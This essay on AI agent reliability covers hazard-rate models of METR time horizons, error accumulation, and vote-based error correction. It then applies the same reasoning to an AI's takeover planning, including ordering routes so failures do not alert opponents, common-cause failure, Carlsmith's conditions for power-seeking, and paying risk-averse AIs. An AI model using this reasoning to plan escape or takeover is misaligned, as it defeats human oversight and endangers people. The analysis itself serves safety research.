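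If the hazard is λ per minute, the chance of surviving t minutes is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

The horizon for any success rate s is the value of t that makes S(t) equal s, which is −ln(s)/λ. Dividing the 80% horizon by the 50% horizon cancels λ:

T₈₀/T₅₀ = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

So the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. As a check, three tasks in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, have a combined chance of 0.8³, or about 51%.

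High reliability is much harder to reach. In Ord's model, the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/700. When he wrote, METR estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, so an agent's 99% horizon would take about four years to reach the length its 50% horizon has today. METR (2026) later estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, which would cut the wait to a little over two years if Ord's model is right.

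Ord tested the ratio on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had measured at the time, and found it close to the prediction. The prediction fits METR's figures for two later models less well.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 min | 56 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |

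According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had recorded, at 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. Its 80% horizon was 9% of its 50% horizon, not 32%.

Measurement error may explain part of the gap. METR's suite had few long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. If the true value were 110 minutes, the model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the measured 27. In January 2026 METR revised the suite, and the number of tasks that take a human at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The revision raised Opus 4.5's 50% horizon to 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729, so a value as low as 110 now looks less likely. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long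 tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

### Why long tasks go better than predicted

If the measurements are roughly right, Opus 4.5 fails surprisingly often on short tasks and does surprisingly well on long ones. One explanation is that an agent's hazard falls as it works. It might be most likely to fail at the start, by misunderstanding the instructions, and less likely to fail once it has a good approach. Ord adopted this view in 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis.

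Statisticians often model a changing hazard with a Weibull curve, which has an extra number k:

S(t) = e^(−(t/c)ᵏ)

Here c is a time scale. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls over time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an earlier analysis that put k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. At those values, the 80% horizon should be between 15% and 28% of the 50% horizon. That range is closer to Opus 4.5's 9% but still too high.

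But the hazard may seem to fall when it doesn't, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half the tasks and 20 hours on the other half, with a constant hazard within each task. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at about 14 minutes and to 50% at about 87 minutes, a ratio of about 16%. Most failures on short tasks are on the hard ones, and nearly all successes on long tasks are on the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first essay, and Zhao proves that curves of the kind METR fits can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

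Zhao then uses repeated runs to test whether the hazard is constant or falls during a task. If it is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a two-hour task once, provided the difficulty per minute is the same. This also holds on average across easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix doesn't change with task length. If the hazard falls during a task, the two-hour task should be easier, because failure is less likely in its second hour than in its first.

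Zhao's main analyses of METR's published data showed no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five leading models in the original data, the evidence suggested a rising hazard. Succeeding twice at a task was typically about as hard as succeeding once at a task 1.3 times as long, so doubling a task's length made success much harder than repeating the task did.

The agents may become more error-prone as they go, or the difficulty for an AI may grow faster than the time a human needs. Telling these apart would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths. The result also depends on assumptions that the data can't verify, such as that runs of a task are independent. When Zhao uses only the tasks in METR's revised suite that METR timed people on, none of the ten leading models clearly shows a rising hazard.

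Any plan that needs high reliability depends on how often agents fail on short tasks. The constant-hazard model, starting from Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, predicts 99% success on tasks of about four minutes. A curve of the type METR fits, drawn through Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons, gives 99% success only on tasks of about seven seconds. Both numbers are extrapolations, and the gap between them shows that we can infer little about reliability near 100% from the two published horizons.

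People seem to do better on long tasks than the simple model, which assumes a constant hazard, predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. The model would then put their success rate on 12-hour tasks under 1%, but it was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though the data also mix people of different abilities, which would produce the same pattern.

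### Adding numbers for thousands of steps

METR's tasks combine planning, knowledge and careful work, so a failure could come from a weakness in any of them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models make mistakes on long tasks even when they know exactly what to do. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

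Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns more than half the time. If its error rate had been constant, it would have been more than 4% per turn, far above what its first answers suggested.

Each model's error rate rose as its own mistakes accumulated. To show this, the researchers filled the conversation history with wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made. Larger models coped better with long histories, but they still did worse when the history contained mistakes. The researchers think this happens because language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and a series of wrong answers is likely to be followed by another. The pⁿ formula leaves out this effect of earlier errors on later ones.

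Models that reason at length before answering didn't have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

The researchers also tested how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900. A test of single steps would hardly detect this difference of about 0.04 percentage points, yet GPT-5 could handle a task five times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet could.

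Simple fixes gave mixed results. When the researchers asked models to check their previous total before each new step, some Gemma models improved at first, but the checks filled the space available for the conversation and accuracy later collapsed. Reasoning models hardly improved because they often failed at the checking, sometimes by making new arithmetic mistakes. Removing old turns from the history worked better because the model saw fewer of its past errors, but this is possible only when the latest total contains everything the model needs.

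The researchers point out that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent has to choose among many actions and may be able to undo its mistakes. They also reviewed published records of failures on three more realistic benchmarks and estimated that earlier errors causing later ones contributed to 20% to 48% of the failures. These figures are rough because the researchers judged the failures by hand.

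### A million moves without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier experiments, leading language models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as more were added.

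Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk version with gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each call to the model covered a single move and contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.

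If the model gives the right answer with probability p and all its wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins the vote with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a single answer per move would have practically no chance of getting through a million moves. A lead of two votes would give a 35% chance, and a lead of three about 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step. A better model could help, but a weak model with good error correction can also go very far.

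This works only if errors on the same move are mostly independent and the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. On a move where the model is right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three would give the right answer just 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead would lower that percentage further.

Some errors were not independent, since the first two answers were both wrong on far more moves than expected by chance. The system threw away long or badly formatted answers, which were often signs that the model was confused, and this removed many of the double errors. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. The system finished without an error, but a single move on which the model was consistently wrong could have ruined the whole run.

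Sinha and colleagues had found that voting helped very little in the adding task. In their experiment, the voting model's input still included its earlier mistakes, while Meyerson's system gave each voter a short, clean description of the current position. This may explain the different results.

The puzzle is very different from an open-ended task. The researchers supplied the strategy, every move had one correct answer, and nobody else was moving the disks. A short computer program could also have solved it. The researchers chose the puzzle to test whether a language model can carry out instructions reliably, and they leave open whether all important tasks can be split into such small steps.

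An AI could use the same method for parts of a real plan, by having many copies check a piece of code or a bank transfer before acting. The method would be less useful for predicting how a government will react to an ultimatum, because all the copies might share the same wrong idea of the government, and there is no fixed list of possible answers to vote on. But real plans can also tolerate more mistakes than the puzzle, in which one wrong move would have spoiled the researchers' perfect run. A business, for example, can survive thousands of mistakes.

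### One attempt or many

Experiments like these usually measure how often an agent succeeds in a single attempt. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, built a simulated company network to test whether AI systems can carry out a long cyberattack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that a later version completed it in 6 of 10.

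If the first version's true success rate was 30% and its attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in three attempts 66% of the time, and at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time. The later version, with a 60% success rate, would succeed at least once in three attempts 94% of the time, but it would succeed in all ten of ten attempts only 0.6% of the time. The same agent could therefore be a serious threat to a company that has to block every attempt, yet a poor choice for a job that allows no failures.

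Ten attempts don't establish the success rate very precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, the chance of at least one success in ten further attempts would be only about 50%.

Retrying also helps less when an agent consistently succeeds or fails at a given task. An agent with a 50% success rate over many tasks may have an even chance on each one, in which case three attempts raise its success rate to 88%. Or it may always succeed at half the tasks and never at the rest, in which case three attempts leave the rate at 50%.

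METR's data are somewhere between the two. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which an agent's runs on the same task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. Applying the formula for repeated trials to an agent's average success rate would therefore overestimate how much it gains from trying again. The formula works for repeated attempts at one task only if the attempts are independent and the agent's chance of success on that task is known. Attacks on a real company may not be independent, because the company may change its passwords after noticing one, whereas a simulated network is reset after each attempt.

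## Fallback routes and the failures they share

A fallback route is a different route to the same goal that remains open after an earlier one has failed. For example, an attacker may still have another way into a company after it changes its passwords. Fallbacks differ from retries and from routes run at the same time. If someone's front-door key won't turn, trying it again is a retry, and walking round to the back door is a fallback. Phoning a locksmith and a flatmate at once is running two routes at the same time.

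The argument that a superintelligence would almost always get its way depends heavily on fallbacks, because an agent with several routes to a goal can have a very good chance overall even if each route has only a mediocre chance of success. The overall chance is lower if the routes tend to fail together.

### Five routes with a shared weakness

With five independent routes that each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is

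1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

Now suppose that a single event, with probability 0.2, blocks all five routes. For each route to keep its overall 30%, it must work 37.5% of the time when the event doesn't happen, since 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. The chance that at least one works is then

0.8 × (1 − 0.625⁵) ≈ 0.72

Each route is as good as before, but the total has fallen from 83% to 72%. The gap widens as the agent adds routes.

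| Number of routes at 30% each | Independent | One event can block them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 49% |
| 5 | 83% | 72% |
| 10 | 97% | 79% |
| 20 | 99.9% | just under 80% |

Adding more such routes can't raise the total chance of success above 80%, because they all fail together 20% of the time. A route that the event can't block therefore helps more than another vulnerable one. A sixth vulnerable route raises the total from 72% to 75%, while an independent one with the same 30% chance of success raises it to 81%.

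Each failure is also evidence that the event has happened. If the agent can't observe the event directly, it should start by giving the event a probability of 20%. After one failure, this rises to 29%, and the next route's chance of success falls from 30% to 27%. After four failures, the event is 62% likely and the fifth route has a 14% chance of success.

### Backup generators and mistaken beliefs

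Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes several ways to calculate it in a 2025 handbook for its risk analysts. The simplest is the beta-factor model, which assumes a certain share of each component's failures comes from causes that disable the whole group at once.

Suppose a plant has three emergency generators and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If 10% of each generator's failures come from a shared cause, that cause alone disables all three one time in 1,000. A fourth generator of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

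The NRC's own models are more detailed and allow a cause to disable only some components. This partial overlap does less harm. If the event in the earlier example could block only three of the five routes, the total would be about 81%.

Components are more likely to fail together if they share a design, an environment or maintenance practices. Buying different kinds of equipment doesn't remove every shared cause. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps both failed because of their packing, the material that seals a pump. Separating components does seem to help, though. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021, the NRC found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units.

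An AI's fallback routes can all depend on the same mistaken belief, just as backup pumps can share a faulty part. Suppose an AI has five ways to gain influence, such as founding a company, publishing articles and advising politicians. These routes look different, but they all depend on nobody being able to tell the AI's writing from a person's. If the AI is wrong about that, humans can expose all five.

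An observer who gives the belief a 20% chance of being false puts the AI's chance of success at 72%. If the AI is certain of the belief, it gives each route a 37.5% chance of working and puts the total at about 90%. If the AI thought of more routes, its estimate would approach 100%, while the observer's would stay below 80%.

A careful planner looks for assumptions that its routes share and adds routes that don't need them. A superintelligence would probably do this better than any human, but only for assumptions it noticed. Some shared needs are also hard to avoid. For example, if the AI runs in a single data centre, all its routes may depend on the data centre staying switched on. Copying itself elsewhere would solve this problem, but the copies would still have the original's mistaken beliefs.

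### When one failure causes another

With a mistaken belief, the fallback was already blocked before the agent tried anything. A failed attempt can also damage a fallback that would otherwise have worked, by alerting opponents or using up money that the fallback needs. For two routes in sequence, the chance of success is

P(first works) + P(first fails) × P(second works | first has failed)

Suppose an AI has a bold route with a 60% chance of success and a quiet route with a 55% chance. If the failure of one doesn't affect the other, the AI succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.82, whichever route it tries first. The table shows how this probability changes if the AI tries the bold route first and its failure affects the quiet route's chance of success.

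| Effect of failing on the bold route | Quiet route's chance afterwards | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| The AI loses every other option | 0% | 60% |
| Opponents are on the alert | 10% | 64% |
| None | 55% | 82% |
| The AI learns something useful | 70% | 88% |

An agent often learns something from a failure. Someone whose offer is turned down may find out what the other side wants, and an AI that discovers people can recognise its writing can switch to routes that don't involve writing.

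The order matters when one failure does more damage than the other. Suppose failing on the bold route alerts opponents, as in the second row, while a failure on the quiet route goes unnoticed. Starting with the bold route gives a 64% chance overall, while starting with the quiet route gives 82% (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.6). The AI should start with the quiet route, even though it is slightly less likely to work, because failing there doesn't reduce the bold route's chance of success. Even if a quiet failure cut that chance from 60% to 25%, starting quietly would still be better, at 66%. Starting with the bold route is better only if that chance drops below 20%.

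The AI could also run both routes at once, so that a failure on one would not alert opponents before the other began. This would bring its chance of success back to 82%, if it had the resources for both. But it would not help against a mistaken belief that defeats both routes, and the AI could not learn from one failure before committing to the other route. The AI therefore has a reason to act on all its routes at once if it mainly fears alerting its opponents, but to try them one at a time if it doubts its own understanding.

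### How people might respond to a failed attempt

How much a failure would hurt an AI's later chances depends largely on how humans respond. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers it plausible that AI systems will steal money or seize infrastructure, for example, and that humans will contain them. Companies might then recall products, and governments might agree on bans that would have seemed impossible before. He cites as a precedent the cutbacks in nuclear power in countries such as the US after well-known accidents. A response like this would make later attempts harder for every AI, including those not involved in the first.

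Carlsmith also gives reasons the response might be inadequate. AI abilities may improve too quickly for people to learn from each failure. Safer systems may cost more or do less, so that careful developers fall behind careless ones. An AI might behave well for a long time after its release because an open attempt isn't yet worth the risk, and people would then have no failure to learn from.

Nate Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, is more pessimistic. He calls it wishful thinking to expect that a warning would wake people up. He cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when by his account the US government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought.

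One AI's failure might even help another. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, suggests that a failed takeover attempt could weaken institutions enough that the next AI to escape control does more damage. He thinks some AIs might attack early, despite a low chance of success, because a rival might otherwise act first. In one of his scenarios, several such AIs fail to take over but do catastrophic damage before humans contain them.

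### Many routes to catastrophe

Some people who estimate the overall risk from AI argue that catastrophe is likely because it could happen in many ways, while others argue that it is unlikely because many things would all have to be true. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a model disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough for disaster, and conjunctive if disaster requires all of them. Disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition in a disjunctive model, and at most as likely as the least likely condition in a conjunctive one.

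In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala argues that AI could lead to catastrophe by many routes. In his summary of the chapter, he says that most discussion has focused on one story, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes from its makers and takes over the world. He agrees with critics that many details of such a specific story could be wrong, but he thinks other stories could end just as badly.

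An AI wouldn't need to escape if its owners released it to make money, or because they were confident that it was safe. It could also run a company while officially only advising it, if its advice had never been wrong and no employee wanted to risk their job by ignoring it. It wouldn't need to be superintelligent either. It might only need to be good enough at a few crucial things, and how good would depend on the world's defences.

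Sotala writes that with a superintelligence "we can assume that the AGI may get basically omnipotent", but he calls this a simplifying assumption that doesn't help with these weaker systems. So his argument for many routes doesn't depend on near-omnipotence. It also covers any disaster, not just takeover, that seriously harms people around the world and kills at least ten million.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded, uses the same kind of reasoning about ability. It argues that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans because it would have many possible advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, any one of which would be enough. But these advantages may share a weakness. If slow experiments limit scientific progress, faster thinking and better mathematics will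 both help less than expected.

### Many conditions at once

Carlsmith's report is the best-known example of an argument from many conditions. He considers whether AI systems that seek power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He breaks this into six claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
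| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

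Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith calls the numbers unstable and says that low and high guesses for each claim would give results from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Only the fifth claim bears on near-omnipotence. Carlsmith doesn't assume that AI systems would win, even after they had done a trillion dollars of damage. If he had treated their victory as certain at that point, his total would have been about 13% instead of 5%. But most of his doubt is about whether they would do that much damage in the first place.

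Soares reaches a very different answer by asking what humanity needs to survive. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. In his model, a leading organisation must have a workable plan for using advanced AI to prevent disaster, and enough time to carry it out. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and managers must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure. If survival requires all of these, a failure in any one of them leads to ruin.

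In a comment on the essay, titotal objected that Soares assumes, without stating it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. This is a good objection, because a human mistake leads to ruin only if an AI then succeeds. If there is a 95% chance that humans fail somewhere, and a 50% chance that an AI defeats them when they do, the chance of ruin is 47.5%.

Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, replied with reasons to expect the AI to win. He argued that human brains did not evolve to do science and that most people can't do even simple mathematics quickly in their heads. He pointed out that the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He called this a strong hint rather than a proof. But Go, like normal chess, doesn't test how much skill is needed to overcome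 a disadvantage.

### How each side can miscount

Whether or not people expect a catastrophe, they can get the answer they expect by making a longer list. Carlsmith warns that people may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so that each extra premise lowers the total. Someone who never goes above 90% can list twenty conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe and conclude that it has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Listing twenty independent ways for it to happen, and giving each a 10% chance because no lower number feels safe, leads to 88%.

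As a partial check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises instead of six and again got about 5%. He acknowledges that this check is weak, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. He adds that a shorter list may leave some of the conditions unstated.

Treating related claims as independent is another mistake. Carlsmith avoids it in principle, because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier claims are true, but it is hard to imagine how different the world would look if they were. Someone who doubts that AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage may not think hard about how much such damage would reveal about their power, and so may set the next probability too low.

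Soares anticipates the same objection to his own argument. He asks whether he is committing what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy", which is making something look improbable by dividing it into many stages. He agrees that his requirements for survival are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is. If survival had ten independent requirements, each with a 50% chance of being met, the chance of survival would be about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet all ten, survival is at least 10% likely. Soares accepts that this sets a minimum on his estimate, but he thinks the minimum is low because he sees little sign of that competence.

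His requirements can also substitute for one another. He grants that a good enough technical solution might make up for poor management or a lack of international coordination. If humanity could manage without some of the requirements, listing them all makes survival look less likely than it is.

An argument that lists conditions for an outcome can miss other ways of reaching it. Carlsmith points out that people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives, so his 5% estimate is a lower bound on the risk. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases.

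Someone who argues from many routes can count the same possibility more than once. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) describes four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage and notes that they aren't mutually exclusive. For example, an AI that had gradually acquired power might then find a way to become much more capable. Adding up the probabilities of overlapping scenarios overstates the chance that at least one of them happens, and five scenarios at 30% each would add up to an impossible 150%.

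Sotala's summary lists several ways for an AI to become capable and several ways for it to gain the freedom to act, but a takeover needs one from each list. Suppose each list has three independent entries with a 30% chance each. The AI then has a 66% chance of becoming capable enough and a 66% chance of getting free, which makes a 43% chance of both if the two are independent. Adding more ways to get free can't raise the total above 66%, because the AI must still become capable enough. Many of these routes could also fail together, since every route that depends on AI systems wanting power would fail if they turn out not to want it.

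Whether a conjunctive or a disjunctive model fits depends on the question. A particular story about AI catastrophe comes true only if all its conditions hold, while the chance of any AI catastrophe has to include every such story. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* says that both kinds of model are simplifications and gives a mixed example, in which disaster happens if two conditions both hold or a third does. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of escaping and a 40% chance of being capable enough to take over, and there is a 10% chance that humans gradually hand over control anyway. If these are independent, the chance of losing control is 1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) × (1 − 0.1), or 28%.

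A correct count of routes may become wrong once someone acts on it, because closing one route can open another. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting powerful AI models to governments and trusted organisations. This might prevent some disasters, but it could also concentrate power in a few hands. Suppose misuse by outsiders and a seizure of power by insiders are independent risks of 20% each. The chance of at least one is then 36%. If restrictions cut the first risk to 10% but raised the second to 30%, the chance of at least one would rise to 37%.

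## When an uncertain plan is worth attempting

Whether an AI attempts a takeover depends not only on its chance of success but also on how much it wants what a takeover would bring, how bad failure would be for it, and the best it could get without trying. Someone with nothing to lose may take a one-in-ten chance, while someone with a happy life may turn down a crime that would succeed nine times in ten. Similarly, an AI might attempt a takeover that would probably fail, or decide against one that would probably work. So even an accurate estimate of its chance of success, over all its routes, would not tell us whether it would try.

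### Carlsmith's framework

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, lists the conditions under which an AI would rationally choose a takeover. The AI must be able to make plans and stick to them, consider a takeover among those plans, and care about results far enough in the future. A month-long takeover wouldn't help an AI that only wants to fetch someone a coffee within five minutes. Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that roughly meet these conditions, because a good AI employee needs most of the same qualities, but he is less sure how far into the future such AIs will care about results.

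The AI's incentives also have to favour the attempt. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith illustrates these incentives with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under a false name. He calls her desire for the money under those conditions "ambition", her reluctance to lie and steal "inhibition", her wish to avoid getting caught "failure aversion", and her contentment with her present job "satisfaction".

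Carlsmith describes these factors in words, but they fit into a short formula. If p is the AI's estimate of its chance of success and U(x) is how much it values outcome x, an attempt is worth making when

p × U(success) + (1 − p) × U(failure) > U(best alternative)

Here U(success) already includes anything the AI dislikes about the steps it would have to take. Solving for p gives the lowest chance of success that the AI would accept:

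p > (U(best alternative) − U(failure)) / (U(success) − U(failure))

Suppose the employee values success at 100, getting caught at 0 and keeping her job at 60. She would steal only if her chance of success were above 60%, so she would not steal at even odds. If she expected to lose her job next week, and her best alternative fell to 20, she would need a chance above only 20%. If her job were safe but she dreaded prison enough to value getting caught at −100, she would need more than 80%.

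The formula assumes that the AI chooses roughly by expected value. Carlsmith also assumes this for simplicity, though he thinks it far from obvious that real AIs will work this way. The p in the formula is the AI's own estimate, so an overconfident AI could attempt a takeover that had almost no chance of working.

### When failure stops mattering

Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages large enough to let an AI dominate the world completely. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting a takeover assumes an even stronger position, in which an AI could take over very easily and by many different methods. This simplifies the AI's decision about whether to attempt a takeover in three ways.

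1. Failure is so unlikely that the AI can ignore how bad it would be.
2. Inhibitions matter less, because the AI can probably find a method that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do. If it refuses to lie, for example, it may find a method that involves nothing it counts as lying.
3. The AI therefore needs to prefer a successful takeover to its best alternative only slightly.

The risk of failure thus would not deter a nearly omnipotent AI. Carlsmith recalls an example from Bostrom's book in which an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. He points out that even a 1% chance that humans would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip would make this plan much less appealing.

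Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure that it has made a paperclip, and that ruling the world would let it become 99.999% sure. A takeover attempt with a 1% chance of failure would reduce its chance of having a paperclip from 99.9% to about 99%. An attempt would make sense only if it had more than a 99.9% chance of success. An AI with such a modest goal would therefore have to be nearly omnipotent before it rebelled. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible, and had few, might rebel with a much lower chance of success.

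Even an easy takeover might not be attractive. Someone who would gladly rule a flourishing kingdom may not want it if seizing it would mean reducing it to a nuclear wasteland. An AI may also care about things it would have to give up during the attempt, just as a person who wanted to spend the week with their family would not leave for a month of hacking to guarantee one paperclip. One could reply that a powerful enough AI would find a way to take over without sacrificing what it cares about, but Carlsmith notes that this means assuming an even more powerful AI than the argument already did.

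Inhibitions would matter more if the AI had only a few methods available. If it could win only by breaking into data centres or lying to people, for example, training it to be reluctant to do those things might stop it. Carlsmith thinks fairly imprecise training might sometimes be enough.

He finds it "worryingly plausible" that a superintelligence could end up powerful enough to take over very easily, especially if AI improves very fast, but he thinks humans may be able to avoid creating such a situation. He suspects that many people who doubt the danger do so because they doubt that any AI will be that powerful, and that they would worry much more if they took the possibility seriously.

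### The value of the best alternative

A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argued that an AI could do better by trading than by fighting. It could campaign for the right to sell its labour and then buy a huge number of paperclips. Fighting would waste resources, and other AIs might help humans resist because a takeover would hinder their own goals. The commenter thought even an easy takeover would be irrational if it left the AI with one paperclip fewer than it could have bought lawfully.

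The commenter added that most people do not share each other's values exactly, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered them. This shows that different goals do not always lead to war. But most people and countries cannot easily conquer all the others, and many times in history a much stronger side has conquered a weaker one. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about what an AI would do if it could win while losing almost nothing.

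Another reader expected the best alternative to a takeover to be worth close to nothing to a misaligned AI, because its values would hardly overlap with ours and it would not believe a promise to share the future. If failure were no worse for the AI than cooperating, it would attempt a takeover if it had any chance of success. The reader thought such an AI would look for plans that seem harmless to us but gradually strengthen its position.

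Even when an AI has a good lawful alternative to violence, that alternative may be bad for humans. Someone replying to the first commenter imagined AIs persuading politicians to legalise the waste heat from their factories, and the factories then multiplying until their heat boils the oceans. The first commenter objected that this would hardly be peaceful if anybody tried to stop it.

### Paying an AI not to gamble

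*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes that companies pay AIs for their work and let them spend the money as they like, subject to safety checks. A misaligned AI that openly pursued its goals would soon face modification or shutdown, so without pay it might have little to lose from a failed rebellion. A paid AI that rebelled and failed would lose its future pay.

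How much an AI would demand in return for not attempting a takeover depends on its attitude to risk. Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of giving it control of everything and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If it values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good, the attempt is worth as much to it as half of everything for certain. If it values resources by their square root, the attempt is worth 0.5 × √1 = 0.5, the same as a quarter of everything for certain, since √0.25 = 0.5. Even a quarter of everything is more than anyone could offer it.

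Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend training AIs to have a value for money that levels off:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. An AI with $500 would already have more than 99% of the value that any amount of money could give it. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the AI makes the same choices between gambles however rich it is. A rich AI would thus be no more willing to risk a rebellion than a poor one.

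Suppose the AI's chance of a successful takeover is p, and it gives probability q to humans keeping a promise to pay it. It prefers to cooperate if the payment is more than

100 × ln(q/(q − p)) dollars

provided that q is greater than p. In the example from *Risk-Averse AIs*, the takeover has a 50% chance of success and the payment is 51% likely to arrive. A promise of about $394 is then enough. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, this is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

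The table compares what it would take to buy off AIs with different attitudes to risk. The linear and square-root columns assume that payment is certain.

| Chance of successful takeover | Linear value | Square-root value | Value that levels off, payment certain | Value that levels off, payment 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% of everything | 25% of everything | $69 | $75 |
| 90% | 90% of everything | 81% of everything | $230 | $294 |
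| 99% | 99% of everything | 98% of everything | $461 | No amount is enough |

When success is nearly certain, an AI whose utility grows with the square root of its money is almost as willing to attempt a plan as a risk-neutral AI. An AI whose utility levels off as it gets more money can still be bought off cheaply, but only if it is more confident of being paid than of winning. A nearly omnipotent AI could hardly be that confident in a human promise.

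Thornley and MacAskill accept that their proposal would not restrain extremely powerful AIs. They hope to use it on earlier AIs, or on the same AIs earlier in training, when they have more reason to doubt that a rebellion would work. For example, an apparent opportunity to escape might be a test. Companies could pay these AIs to reveal that their goals are misaligned, or to help make later AIs safe.

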